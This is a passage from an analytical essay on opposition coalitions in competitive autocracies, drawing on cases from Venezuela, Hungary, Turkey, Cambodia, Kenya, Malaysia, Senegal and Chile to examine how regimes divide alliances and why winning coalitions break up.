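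The government had barred Machado from public office a few months before the primary, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in January 2024. She named Corina Yoris, a retired professor, to run in her place, but the opposition could not get into the electoral council's system to register her. At the last moment the alliance registered Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat, to hold its place on the ballot. In April its parties agreed to keep him as their candidate, and an opposition governor who had also registered, Manuel Rosales, stood aside. Machado then toured the country asking people to vote for González. As with Faye in Senegal, a vote for him was in effect a vote for the politician whom the government had excluded.

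The opposition expected fraud and prepared to document the result. When voting ends, each Venezuelan voting machine prints a tally sheet, and party witnesses can take a copy. Volunteers across the country collected and scanned these copies, then sent them to safe places. On the night of 28 July 2024, the electoral council announced that Maduro had won. It later reported 52 percent for him and 43 for González but, unlike in earlier elections, did not publish results by polling station.

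Within days, the opposition put scans of its tally sheets online. The sheets, from about 83 percent of voting tables, showed 7.3 million votes for González and 3.3 million for Maduro. Missing reports can mislead if they come mainly from government strongholds, as the earlier example of a sample count showed, but here they could not have changed the winner. The electoral council put total valid votes at about 12.4 million, and the published sheets covered nearly 10.9 million. If Maduro had won all the remaining 1.5 million, González would still have led by about 2.5 million.

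The government called the sheets forgeries but did not publish its own sheets. The Carter Center, which had sent observers at the electoral council's invitation, said the election could not be considered democratic. Venezuela's Supreme Court confirmed Maduro's victory in August, and González left for Spain in September after a court ordered his arrest. Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

Venezuela's alliance put one serious opponent on the ballot, brought out his voters and collected proof that he had won, which are the things an alliance can do most directly. But unlike Chile's opposition in 1988, it could not rely on commanders willing to contradict the ruler. The defence minister and the high command publicly backed Maduro, and the security forces arrested about 2,000 people after protests began. Senior officers and officials also had much more to lose than Pinochet's commanders,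 since several faced criminal charges in the United States.

The opposition split over the parliamentary and regional elections of May 2025. Machado called for a boycott, while Rosales and Henrique Capriles, a former presidential candidate, took part. The government won easily. In January 2026, American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The coalition neither removed Maduro nor replaced him, so his fall does not count as a delayed victory for it.

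Researchers who rely on official results would record Venezuela's 2024 election as a loss for a united opposition that won 43 percent of the vote. They would then group González with Márki-Zay, who conceded that most voters had chosen someone else. González should count as a success in studies of whether coalitions attract votes, but not in studies of whether they remove governments.

### One party or one alliance?

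Hungary is the best test of Şar and Musil's argument because the same government beat an alliance and then lost to a single party four years later, although much else had changed by then.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Conservative mayor leading six parties | Former Fidesz insider leading one |
| Economy | Strong growth the year before | Three years of near stagnation |
| Main events | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Pardon scandal and corruption reports |
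| Government's media advantage | Very large | Very large |
| Turnout | 70% | 79% |

The economy is an obvious rival explanation for Orbán's defeat. *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (Szakacs, 2026) reports that Orbán thought media coverage of wealthy businessmen close to Fidesz had probably contributed to it. Voters forgive corruption more easily when living standards are rising. Yet prices rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 without helping any opposition party, and Fidesz was in serious trouble only after Magyar appeared in 2024. This suggests that economic discontent hurt Fidesz only once it faced a credible challenger. But the pardon scandal came at the same time, so it is impossible to say how well Magyar would have done without it.

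Media control does not explain the change as easily. Hispán reports that in 2026 the government and Fidesz received about 65 percent of the airtime in public television's main news coverage, most of it neutral or positive, while Tisza received 29 percent, mostly negative. The government had also removed the limits on campaign spending. But its advantage online had shrunk. In 2022, groups close to Fidesz had spent heavily on Facebook advertising. By 2026 the large platforms had restricted paid political advertisements, and Magyar's own videos attracted more reactions than Fidesz's posts. A party with a popular leader could benefit from this more than an alliance with several competing spokesmen.

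The choice of candidate probably mattered in Hungary and Turkey, but the usual advice to pick a moderate is not enough. Márki-Zay and Magyar were both conservatives, but Magyar controlled his party and had two years to build it before the election. González had neither an organisation of his own nor a national reputation, but Machado's authority over the alliance made up for this, and by the opposition's count he won more than twice as many votes as Maduro.

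An alliance can choose its leader late and still win. Serbia's opposition agreed on Koštunica seven weeks before the vote, which left it less time than Turkey's opposition had after agreeing on Kılıçdaroğlu. The Turkish delay did more harm because it ended in a public quarrel over whether the candidate could win. In Hungary, Márki-Zay had almost six months to campaign after his primary, but the war in Ukraine began near the end of that period and changed what the campaign was about.

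Programmes are harder to judge, because no evidence from Turkey or Hungary separates a programme's effect from the popularity of the person presenting it. Commentators also tend to call a message disciplined or confused depending on whether it won. Turkey's alliance had too much policy, and Hungary's, according to Şar and Musil, struggled to produce a common platform. Magyar kept returning to hospitals, schools, trains and corruption, and a party can choose such themes more easily when it does not have to negotiate them with five others.

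Gathering the existing opposition vote behind one party would not have been enough in Hungary. The 2022 alliance won 1.9 million list votes, and Tisza won almost 3.4 million. Fidesz lost about 600,000 between the two elections. Even if all of those votes had gone to Tisza, more than 800,000 of its additional votes must have come from smaller parties or from people who had not voted in 2022. Magyar's success in reaching new voters therefore mattered more than uniting existing opposition voters, which the 2022 alliance had already largely done. Şar and Musil discuss this broader appeal, but it is a different advantage from having only one party.

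Their argument is also hard to use as advice. They write that a failed alliance discredits the idea of opposition unity and leaves a space that one party can fill. If so, the defeats of 2022 and 2023 helped produce the later victories, and party leaders could not simply have chosen the second approach at the start. Tisza barely existed in 2022, and the CHP ran alone in 2024 partly because the Good Party had turned it down. Leaders who refuse every alliance in the hope that voters will unite behind one opposition party may instead split the vote, as Kenya's opposition leaders did in 1992.

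Whether Hungary's 2026 election is evidence against coalitions depends on how researchers define them. Wahman would count Tisza as a united opposition, but under Golder's definition it won without a coalition. Four members of the 2022 alliance withdrew from the election, which falls somewhere between the two definitions. They received no seats or ministries in return, and their withdrawal left opposition voters with few choices besides Tisza.

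Four elections in two countries are too few to refute the larger studies, particularly since Şar and Musil chose these countries because an alliance had failed and a party had then succeeded. But they show that an alliance can lose voters its members had when they ran separately, and that a dominant opposition party can sometimes unite the opposition without a deal. Turkey's next presidential election, due by 2028, will be a harder test for the CHP. If no candidate wins more than half the vote in the first round, the CHP will need the supporters of parties it beat in 2024.

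## How regimes break up coalitions, and what follows a near miss

Venezuela's government kept María Corina Machado off the ballot in 2024, and Turkey's has jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul. Both governments have also used subtler methods, which seldom hurt every opposition party equally. If an offer, an arrest or a new rule gives one party more to lose by cooperating, an alliance can break up even though its other members still want it.

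### Offers to one partner

A president can offer one opposition politician a cabinet post and leave the others wondering who will be next. After Cameroon's 1992 election, President Paul Biya appointed eight opposition members to his cabinet, and he appointed more after later elections. According to *Democratic Subversion*, five opposition candidates ran in 1992 and 22 in 2011, when the median candidate won less than 1 percent of the vote.

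These offers appeal most to a leader who needs money and does not expect to head the alliance. In the earlier bargaining example, when the government's favour was worth 1, party B had to be at least 67 percent sure that its partner would keep its promise. If the government raises the favour to 1.5, the alliance is no longer the better choice even if party B trusts its partner completely. The leader of party A is harder to tempt because he wants to be president, and the incumbent will not offer him that.

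In the study's data on 35 African countries, 62 percent of incumbents had appointed at least one opposition politician before the next election. The study finds about 1.9 more presidential candidates in elections that followed such appointments (95 percent confidence interval about 0.3 to 3.5), after adjusting for party strength, electoral rules, wealth and other conditions. The pattern also appears when the count excludes candidates who won less than 1 percent of the vote.

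*Democratic Subversion* argues that this strategy also works where the law provides for a runoff. Oppositions in its sample won 54 percent of second rounds but only 7 percent of the elections that ended in the first, so incumbents have good reason to avoid a runoff. But an incumbent with 45 percent of the vote lacks a majority however many candidates split the rest, so splitting the opposition helps him only if it discourages some opposition voters or sends a weaker challenger into the second round.

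Giving opposition leaders cabinet posts can also strengthen them as rivals. After Raila Odinga joined Kenya's cabinet in 2001, his party's donations at public fundraising rallies rose from about $3,000 a month to over $5,500, and the next year he led the walkout that helped defeat the ruling party. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade served in Abdou Diouf's cabinet before beating him in 2000. Leaders of cohesive parties whose supporters strongly dislike the government are harder to tempt.

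### Arrests and bans

On 18 March 2025, Istanbul University cancelled İmamoğlu's degree, which he needed to run for president. Police detained him the next day. A court jailed him on corruption charges on 23 March, the day his party, the CHP, held a primary to nominate him. The party invited non-members to cast symbolic votes and said about 15 million people took part. That November, prosecutors asked for a sentence of more than 2,000 years. *Opposition and Resilience Strategies against Democratic Backsliding* (Somer and McCoy 2026) counts nearly twenty other popular CHP mayors among those arrested in the crackdown.

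Arresting one party's best candidate leaves the other parties' candidates free to run. The leaders of those parties may fear that they will be next if they defend the prisoner, or see a chance to take his place as the opposition's candidate. The government can also choose its opponent by jailing a popular politician and sparing a weak one. *Five lessons from Africa's 2025 elections* (Amakoh, 2026) reports that incumbents in Tanzania, Côte d'Ivoire and Burundi sidelined opposition leaders before that year's votes.

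The best-tested answer to disqualification is a substitute candidate. Bond's *A super year of not-so-super elections* (2024) argues that Venezuela's opposition made rigging harder by agreeing to support one candidate however many others the government disqualified. Machado's primary victory had given her the authority to name a replacement, which made the agreement easier to keep. The substitute kept the opposition's votes together, but the government did not accept the count. In Senegal, Ousmane Sonko prepared three stand-ins, and one of them became president.

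### Who controls the party's name

A court can also take over a party without banning it. In June and July 2020, Venezuela's Supreme Court suspended the leaders of Acción Democrática, Primero Justicia and Voluntad Popular and appointed new boards. Two of the new heads had already been expelled by their parties. The ousted leaders boycotted that December's parliamentary election, but the court-appointed boards ran candidates under the parties' names and symbols. A loyal voter who looked for the familiar logo would have voted for people the party had disowned. The government's alliance won more than 90 percent of the seats.

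These were three of the four main opposition parties. Jiménez (2021), in *Contesting Autocracy*, lists the three as barred from taking part, but not the fourth, Un Nuevo Tiempo. Being able to register candidates makes a party less dependent on its barred partners and makes them more dependent on it. In 2024, Un Nuevo Tiempo's leader, Manuel Rosales, was able to register as a presidential candidate when Machado's first choice of substitute could not.

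A joint ballot label offers some protection, because a party that has lost its own name can still campaign under the alliance's. Venezuela's opposition parties gave up their separate tickets for a joint one in the 2013 presidential election. The authorities barred that label from the 2018 presidential election, but Edmundo González ran on it in 2024. The protection therefore depends on the government allowing the label on the ballot.

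Turkey's courts have intervened similarly in the CHP. In September 2025, a court removed the party's Istanbul leadership and put a former CHP politician in charge. Somer and McCoy's study, published in June 2026, reports that another court had just annulled the party's 2023 convention, removed party leader Özgür Özel, and reinstated Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. When Özel refused to leave, riot police forced him and his supporters out of party headquarters. He demanded new primaries and took his campaign to the streets.

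The methods that divide coalitions can also be used against a single party. The CHP had no partner for the government to win over in 2024, but a court could restore its former leader. Somer and McCoy think the crackdown has also brought the opposition parties closer together and pushed the CHP to work with protest movements, which it had long failed to do.

Spoiler parties imitate the opposition's name without taking it over. In Venezuela's 2015 parliamentary election, a small party with a similar label, MIN-Unidad, appeared on the ballot beside the opposition alliance, the Mesa de la Unidad Democrática (MUD). In one district, MIN-Unidad ran a young man called Ismael García against the well-known opposition politician of the same name. Such confusion is most dangerous to parties that have given up their own labels, because their supporters have to look for an unfamiliar one. The MUD taught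 voters where to find its ticket on the ballot, and it won 112 of the 167 seats.

### Rules that penalise smaller partners

Gumuscu and Esen recall in *How Erdoğan's Populism Won Again* that Turkey's old 10 percent threshold for entering parliament gave the AKP a huge seat bonus in 2002. In 2018, parties in an alliance could pass the threshold together, and each district's seats went first to alliances and then to their members. A 2022 law lowered the threshold to 7 percent, an apparent concession to small parties, but also allocated seats directly to each party. A small partner's votes could no longer help the alliance win a seat unless that partner ran on a joint list.

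Turkey divides each list's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the largest results. Suppose a district has five seats, the ruling party has 46 percent of the vote, and allied parties A, B and C have 29, 14 and 11.

| Rule | Ruling party | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 rule, separate lists | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 rule, separate lists | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 rule, joint list | 2 | 3 seats for all three to share | | |

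Under the new rule, B loses its seat to the ruling party, while A keeps both of its seats. To recover the seat, B has to ask for a place on A's list. That gives A more power over B, but A's supporters then have to vote for B's politicians.

Four small parties avoided near-certain elimination in 2023 by running on the CHP's lists, which somewhat hurt the CHP. The law made the partners' contributions and rewards look much more unequal, but it did not prevent the alliance.

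### Appeals to ethnic and ideological divisions

Governments can also try to make one partner's voters ashamed of their allies. At a rally in May 2023, Erdoğan showed a doctored video in which a leader of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, appeared to join in Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign song. The implied link to the PKK was especially awkward for the nationalist Good Party, whose voters were the most likely to object. Kılıçdaroğlu could not respond by attacking Kurdish politicians, because he needed their voters.

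Somer and McCoy describe "pernicious polarisation", in which a society's many differences line up along a single division between "us" and "them". Government supporters then tolerate abuses because they fear the other side more. Opposition parties can focus on defending their own camp and neglect voters outside it.

Somer and McCoy compare two responses to this problem in Turkey. Kılıçdaroğlu tried to make peace with groups his party had mistreated, which seems to have won him few if any votes. İmamoğlu's 2019 "radical love" campaign in Istanbul emphasised what he had in common with AKP supporters, and he won. Somer and McCoy consider the second approach more effective, but İmamoğlu was also a more popular candidate and ran in a city more favourable to the opposition.

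A specific promise, such as the Malaysian opposition's early choice of a Malay prime minister, works best when one identifiable worry divides the partners' voters.

### Repression and unity in Venezuela

Repression can unite an opposition as well as divide it. Jiménez used 129 interviews with politicians, journalists, academics and former members of the regime to study how Venezuela's opposition parties worked together between 1999 and 2018. She argues that they form lasting alliances when repression is moderate. When repression is low, each party thinks it can succeed alone. When it is high, open cooperation can lead to prison or exile, so some politicians cooperate in secret, while others withdraw or make deals with the government.

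Under Hugo Chávez's first government, from 1999 to 2005, opposition parties still had seats, friendly media and some independent judges. Parties, unions and business groups pursued competing plans, including a failed coup, a general strike and an election boycott. Chávez then closed Venezuela's oldest television station in 2007 and won the right to unlimited re-election in 2009. Opposition leaders told Jiménez these events had convinced them that none of their parties could win alone.

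Nearly 30 parties joined the MUD and gave it written rules. They aimed for consensus, but a decision could also pass with the support of three-fifths of the members, or of members representing 70 percent of the opposition's vote, so the government could not block it by winning over one small party. The parties chose joint candidates by consensus or through primaries. In 2014 some leaders broke ranks and called mass protests, but the alliance survived and won the parliamentary election the next year.

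President Nicolás Maduro responded to that victory by stripping the parliament of its power and setting up a rival assembly. In October 2017 the opposition won five of the 23 governorships, and the new assembly required the winners to take an oath before it. The MUD had said none of them would, but the four governors from Acción Democrática did. The fifth, from Primero Justicia, refused and lost his post. Rosales then announced he would run for the vacant governorship, and leaders of Primero Justicia and Voluntad Popular called for a new alliance without his party and Acción Democrática.

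The oath was effective at dividing the alliance because swearing it broke the alliance's common position, while a governor who refused lost his job and bore that loss alone. A written pact could have committed the parties in advance to expel anyone who swore, but it could not have compensated governors for losing their jobs if they refused.

Jiménez's theory fits these events well, partly because she developed it by studying the same country. Her interviews are good evidence of what opposition leaders feared, although some may have blamed repression for their own mistakes. The 2024 election is a harder test for the theory because the opposition held a primary and openly backed one candidate despite severe repression. High repression evidently does not rule out a formal alliance, particularly when voters have already chosen its leader.

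### When a coalition nearly wins

The MUD won the 2015 parliamentary election, but Maduro still controlled the courts and the army, and the defeat frightened him into using them. Oren Samet's *When you come at the king* examines a similar danger across many countries. Samet calls an election "nearly stunning" when the opposition comes very close to victory but does not take power. The government then knows it could lose next time, and it still has the means to prevent that.

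His data cover 286 elections from 1990 to 2022 in countries where the same leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. Oppositions formed coalitions in 58 of them (20 percent), and 28 of the 286 elections (10 percent) led to a change of government. According to *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary from Stanford's CDDRL, the median coalition won 36 percent of the vote, compared with 13 percent for the median individual party.

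Three parties with 13 percent each would have 39 percent between them, so the gap shows how much larger a coalition's challenge usually is, but not how many extra votes parties win by uniting.

Samet then looks at what happened after elections that the government survived. Where the opposition did moderately well, countries tended to become somewhat more democratic, perhaps because rulers made concessions. Where the opposition's share approached 50 percent, democracy scores fell sharply, and the decline continued into at least the medium term. Near misses were also associated with more fraud and intimidation at the next election, and with more physical abuses such as torture and killing three years later. These associations were weaker, possibly because governments have other tools, such as restricting media access.

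Leaving out the elections that governments lost may exaggerate the danger of a near miss. When the opposition wins about half the vote, some rulers concede and drop out of the comparison. Those who remain are more likely to be willing to cheat or use force, and many might have become more repressive anyway. When the opposition wins only 15 percent, no ruler has to decide whether to concede, so mild and harsh governments both stay in the data. Countries where the opposition can win 45 percent may also have more freedom to lose.

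Opposition parties also risk repression when they do well in elections, whether or not they ran in a coalition. Turkey's government cracked down on the CHP after the party won local elections mostly on its own. Malaysia's government jailed Anwar Ibrahim again in 2015, two years after it nearly lost power, but it still lost the next election.

The risk an opposition takes by uniting depends on how much more likely victory becomes. Suppose a coalition raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of a near miss by 30. The coalition is then worth forming only if a victory would do more than three times as much good as a near miss would do harm. Samet does not advise parties to avoid coalitions, and they cannot aim for a moderately good result anyway, since no party can control its vote that precisely.

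### Cambodia, 2012 to 2017

Samet's main case is Cambodia, where Prime Minister Hun Sen had helped keep the opposition divided during the 2000s. The strongest opposition party won only 22 percent of the vote in 2008. In 2012 that party, led by Sam Rainsy, merged with Kem Sokha's Human Rights Party to form the Cambodia National Rescue Party (CNRP). Hun Sen was confident enough to pardon Rainsy, who returned from exile shortly before the July 2013 election.

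*Reassessing Cambodia's Patronage System(s) and the End of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020) reports that the ruling party won by only 49 percent to 44. The two opposition parties that merged into the CNRP had together won about 29 percent in 2008, so the merger alone cannot explain the CNRP's result. Many voters had also grown tired of the government.

The CNRP alleged fraud and refused to take its seats, and security forces attacked its supporters when they protested. Hun Sen also made concessions, including reforming the election commission. In 2015 his bodyguards beat opposition lawmakers outside parliament, and he withdrew Rainsy's pardon. In February 2017 Rainsy resigned as party leader because a planned law would let the courts dissolve parties whose leaders had criminal convictions.

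His resignation did not save the party. A government-commissioned survey had found the CNRP even more popular than in 2013, and the party did well again in the local elections of June 2017. Police arrested Sokha for treason that September, and the Supreme Court dissolved the party in November. The ruling party won every seat in 2018. VOD English, a Cambodian news site, later reported that Rainsy was living in France and that Sokha was banned from politics.

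After the near miss in 2013, Hun Sen at first tried concessions, and the ban came four years later. The order of events suggests that the 2013 result was only a first warning and that he acted when he expected to lose the next election. Because the opposition had merged into one party, he had no separate partners to set against each other, but one court ruling was enough to remove the whole opposition from the ballot.

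### Did the government cause the split?

Court orders and cabinet appointments are public, so governments often leave clear evidence that they interfered. It is harder to show that the opposition would otherwise have stayed together. In Venezuela, the 2014 protests divided the MUD without any offer or order from the government. According to a Wilson Center paper, partial victories can also strain an alliance, because leaders who have won something may no longer want to share it.

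The 2017 oath is stronger evidence of an engineered split. The MUD had a common position, the government demanded an oath that no Venezuelan law required, and the parties divided over it within days. Jiménez's interviewees also said that some politicians who broke with the alliance that December did so to avoid prison or exile. But most of this testimony came from their rivals, and not everyone who favours taking part in unfair elections has been bribed or threatened.

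*Democratic Subversion* offers the best statistical evidence linking the appointment of opponents to extra candidates. The link remains when the study looks only at countries with weak party systems, and when it adjusts for the number of candidates at the previous election. These checks address the possibilities that weak parties split without any encouragement and that presidents simply appoint opponents where there are already many small parties. The study also estimates that unmeasured differences would have to influence appointments 6.7 times as strongly as the measured ones to explain the link. A purely accidental link is therefore unlikely, but a president may still offer posts to politicians he already knows are planning to leave an alliance.

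In Turkey, members of the CHP brought the case against their own party's 2023 convention, alleging that Özel's side had bought votes. Özel and Kılıçdaroğlu were already at odds, but the court reopened a leadership contest that the party had settled more than two years earlier.

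## What happens after a coalition wins

Opposition coalitions often break up after they win, without interference from the government they defeated. Of the five winning coalitions in the earlier case histories, four ended within three years of taking office. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often winning coalitions break up.

| Country | Main partners | Time from taking office to the break |
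|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Koštunica and Đinđić | 10 months |
| Malaysia | Mahathir and Anwar | 21 months |
| Senegal | Faye and Sonko | 2 years |
| Kenya | Kibaki and Odinga | Almost 3 years |
| Chile | Christian Democrats and Socialists | They governed together for 20 years |

### Why victory weakens a pact

While a ruler is in power, coalition partners who disagree about almost everything else can agree that he should leave office. His defeat removes that reason to cooperate and forces them to make decisions they had put off, such as whom to prosecute.

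The winner also needs his partners less after the election. An alliance may have to win 60 percent of the vote to beat a government that cheats, but a president can pass laws with a bare majority in parliament. If his own party falls short of a majority, he can often get the remaining votes from members of the defeated party, who have just lost their access to state money. He then has less reason to give his partners ministries that could go to his own supporters.

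Courts rarely enforce a private agreement about ministries, and many constitutions let the president choose ministers freely. A disappointed partner can threaten to leave, but the threat works only if leaving would hurt the president's party. In the earlier bargaining example, party B helped party A win in return for a ministry. If A values that ministry at 3, it has reason to keep its promise only if it would lose more than 3 from B's departure.

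Junior partners may also leave because someone else offers them more. *Motståndskraft i konkurrensutsatta autokratier* ("Resilience in competitive autocracies") (Wahman 2013) gives this risk as one reason new governments keep unfair rules. A president who expects his partners to desert him before the next election benefits from partisan courts and a compliant broadcaster.

### Kenya's two agreements

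The two halves of Kenya's coalition agreed in an October 2002 memorandum of understanding to share the cabinet equally. President Kibaki gave Raila Odinga's Liberal Democrats less than half the posts, and in 2004 he brought in politicians from KANU, the party the coalition had defeated. A constitutional conference that year proposed a powerful prime minister, the office Odinga had been counting on, but the government had the draft rewritten to leave most power with the president.

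Odinga and several other ministers campaigned alongside KANU against the new draft constitution. On 21 November 2005, 58 percent of voters rejected it. Two days later, Kibaki dismissed his whole cabinet, and he left the ministers who had opposed the draft out of the next one. Kenya's experience supports Gandhi's doubt that a promise to reduce the president's powers would survive the election of a new president.

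Odinga ran against Kibaki in 2007, and more than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed the disputed result. Under a settlement reached in February 2008, Odinga became prime minister. This time parliament wrote the power-sharing deal into law, Kibaki could not dismiss Odinga at will, and Odinga's party was the largest in parliament. The two men quarrelled constantly but governed together until 2013, so personal distrust cannot fully explain why the first agreement failed. The second had better legal protection, though foreign mediators and the fear of more killing also helped to preserve it.

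### Serbia and Malaysia

After the coalition won in Serbia, its two main rivals each led a different institution. Vojislav Koštunica was president of Yugoslavia, and Zoran Đinđić became prime minister of Serbia, the larger of its two republics, in January 2001. That June, Đinđić's government sent Milošević to the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, and Koštunica said nobody had told him. Koštunica's party left the Serbian government in August. The remaining partners expelled the party from the coalition in 2002 and tried to take away its seats in parliament.

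Koštunica's nationalism had made him a good candidate, but it also made him a difficult coalition partner. He had promised to serve for only a year but stayed until Yugoslavia ceased to exist in early 2003. An assassin killed Đinđić that March, and the coalition dissolved before the end of the year. In 2004 Koštunica became prime minister of Serbia with the support of Milošević's old party. Levitsky and Way still count Serbia among the countries that became democracies in this period, so a country can democratize even if the coalition that changed its government falls apart.

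The Malaysian agreement set no date for Mahathir Mohamad to hand over to Anwar Ibrahim. On 21 February 2020, the leaders of their alliance, Pakatan Harapan, once again left the timing to Mahathir. Two days later, politicians from his party, Bersatu, met members of UMNO, PAS and a faction of Anwar's own party at a hotel near Kuala Lumpur to arrange a new majority. Bersatu left the alliance on 24 February, eleven members of parliament defected from Anwar's party, and Mahathir resigned. On 1 March, Muhyiddin Yassin of Bersatu became prime minister with support from UMNO and PAS.

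The rule that a Malaysian prime minister needs a majority in parliament had protected Anwar, but it also let members form a different majority without an election. When Bersatu changed sides, it had 26 seats, twice as many as it had won in 2018, because UMNO politicians had joined it. A 2022 constitutional amendment takes away the seats of members who leave their party, but it would not have stopped Bersatu because it still allows a whole party to change sides.

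### Faye and Sonko

The quarrel between Bassirou Diomaye Faye and Ousmane Sonko, who belonged to the same party, Pastef, shows that a movement can split over power much as a coalition does. Faye had run for president in 2024 only because Sonko could not, and he made Sonko his prime minister. Africanews, in *Ousmane Sonko warns opponents after being elected PASTEF party chief* (2026), traces the tensions to July 2025, when Sonko publicly complained of a "problem of authority" in the country. They also disagreed about Senegal's debt, as Faye was willing to negotiate a new loan from the International Monetary Fund and Sonko wanted the country to manage without one.

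Faye dismissed Sonko on 22 May 2026. But Sonko was in a stronger position than Odinga had been in 2005, because his party, Pastef, held 130 of the 165 seats in the National Assembly. The deputies elected him speaker, and the party re-elected him as its leader in June.

The two men then used their offices against each other. According to Libnanews' *Sénégal : Ousmane Sonko appelle à dissoudre l'Assemblée* (2026), the government submitted a revised budget on 18 September, and the Assembly rejected it on 3 November. Faye put it into force by decree on 19 November. The constitution allows this if parliament has not held a final vote on a budget within sixty days, but Pastef's deputies argued that the rule did not let him override an outright rejection. On 25 November they passed a demand for the decree's withdrawal by 128 votes to 9.

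The next day Sonko called on Faye to dissolve the Assembly as soon as the constitution allowed, on 2 December. He presumably expected Pastef to win the new election. Faye replied, as quoted in allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), that dissolution was not a menu to serve according to the customer. The Rio Times' *Senegal Speaker Wants Parliament Dissolved* (2026) found no report of a dissolution decree by 3 December. Faye could remove Sonko from the government but not from the leadership of Pastef, which had brought them both to power.

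### How Chile's coalition lasted

Chile's Concertación won four presidential elections in a row and governed from 1990 to 2010. The electoral system inherited from Pinochet's government gave the coalition's parties a strong reason to stay together. Each district elected two members of Congress, and a list won both seats only if it got more than twice as many votes as the next list. Otherwise, the top two lists won one seat each.

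If the Concertación won 54 percent of the vote in a district and the right won 43, each would win one seat. If the Concertación's parties ran three separate lists and won 21, 18 and 15 percent, the right would win both seats, because 43 is more than twice 21.

A list could have only two candidates per district, so the parties had to negotiate which of them would run where. They bargained over all the districts at once, so a party that gave way in one could gain something in another. They settled most disputes over the presidency by primary. The Christian Democrats, who had supplied the first two presidents, accepted the result when Ricardo Lagos, from the left of the coalition, beat their candidate in the 1999 primary. Presidents could not serve two terms in a row, so a party that lost the nomination could expect another chance within a few years.

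The parties also divided government posts in a way that let them watch one another, often pairing a minister from one party with a deputy from another. Politicians who ran in difficult districts and lost could hope for a government job, which made it easier to find candidates for those races.

Fear of the old regime also kept the coalition disciplined. Pinochet commanded the army until 1998, and soldiers twice staged shows of force while Patricio Aylwin was president. Unelected senators helped the right block constitutional reforms.

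It is impossible to tell from Chile alone which of these conditions mattered most. The electoral system cannot explain why the Chilean parties first united, because they did so in 1988, before it existed. Parties that split the vote are also at a disadvantage in Malaysia's single-member districts, yet Pakatan Harapan's government lasted less than two years. An important difference may be whether a dissatisfied partner had other parties it could join. Bersatu could join parties whose voters largely agreed with its own. Chile's Socialists could hardly join the parties that had supported Pinochet, and doing so would have badly hurt the Christian Democrats.

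The coalition weakened as these conditions changed. Pinochet died in 2006. In 2009 a young Socialist congressman, Marco Enríquez-Ominami, left his party and won 20 percent in the first round of the presidential election. The Concertación's candidate, former president Eduardo Frei, narrowly lost the runoff in January 2010. Chile abolished the two-seat districts in 2015, and at the next election, in 2017, the Christian Democrats ran separately from the left. The timing suggests the electoral system had helped hold the parties together, but the split may also have happened because the fear of a return to military rule had faded and the alliance had taken in the Communists.

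### Whether the winners restore democracy

Except to the politicians who lose out, a broken pact matters less than whether the new government gives up the unfair advantages it inherits. *How Oppositions Turn Authoritarian* (Choi and Shen-Bayh 2025) examines more than 40 African elections since 1990 in which an opposition candidate defeated an incumbent who had been eroding democracy. In half of these cases, democracy then stagnated or declined.

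Choi and Shen-Bayh give two reasons why former opposition leaders use repressive methods once in power. New leaders inherit weak legislatures, politicised courts and state agencies that serve whoever is in power, all of which are much easier to use than to rebuild. Years of repression have also taught them which methods work. Someone who has spent months in court on a flimsy charge knows how well such a charge can keep a rival from campaigning. Their main examples are Malawi and Zambia, where new governments manipulated the courts and prosecuted opponents selectively.

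These two mechanisms are hard to separate, because almost every winner inherits the institutions and has also suffered under them. A useful comparison would be between lifelong opponents and recent defectors from the ruling party. Both take over the same courts, but the defectors have less experience of being on the wrong side of them. If they abuse power just as often, inheritance is probably the more important reason. (They may of course have learned the same methods by using them.)

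In Malawi, President Lazarus Chakwera, whose alliance had won in 2020, lost the September 2025 election and conceded.

Judging the finding that half of these victories disappointed also requires a comparison with countries where the government won. Wahman makes this comparison in a Swedish article on competitive authoritarian regimes between 1989 and 2010. He leaves out the year of the election because democracy ratings tend to jump when power changes hands. On a scale that combines two well-known indices, countries with new governments did not clearly improve more than countries that re-elected the old one. On the Polity index alone, the countries with new governments did worse. He concludes that turnovers do not generally make these regimes more democratic.

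Wahman did find that democracy improved where parties were well institutionalised, that is, where they competed regularly, had lasting social support and did not depend on one leader. A government formed by such parties has less reason to fear that its members will suddenly defect, and its supporters are more likely to punish it for abandoning reform. A well-organised former ruling party can also hold the new government to account. Where the old party existed mainly to distribute money, its politicians tend to join the winners once the money is gone. Wahman contrasts Ghana after 2000, which had well-institutionalised parties, with Kenya after 2002, which did not.

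*How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) gives a more hopeful count. It finds that 20 leaders who were eroding democracy have left office since 1999 before completing the change to authoritarian rule. In 15 of these cases, the successor stopped or reversed the erosion. But not all of these leaders lost an election, and the count leaves out Venezuela and Nicaragua, where the damage went furthest. It also treats stopping the decline as a success, whereas Choi and Shen-Bayh count stagnation as a disappointment. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to expect from a new government.

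The findings also depend on the period studied. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, cites research finding that 90 percent of democracies that recovered from autocratic capture in the last thirty years suffered another autocratic episode within five years.

### Hungary under a single party

Péter Magyar has governed Hungary since May 2026 without coalition partners. His party, Tisza, has enough seats to change the constitution on its own. He does not have to give ministries to other parties, and none can bring down his government by leaving it, but he also has no coalition partner who could restrain him.

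Fidesz's appointees still had years left in office. Scheppele, writing before Magyar changed the constitution, describes how they could have removed Magyar. A council of three Orbán appointees could veto the budget. If parliament had no budget by 31 March, the president, also chosen by Fidesz, could dissolve it and call an election.

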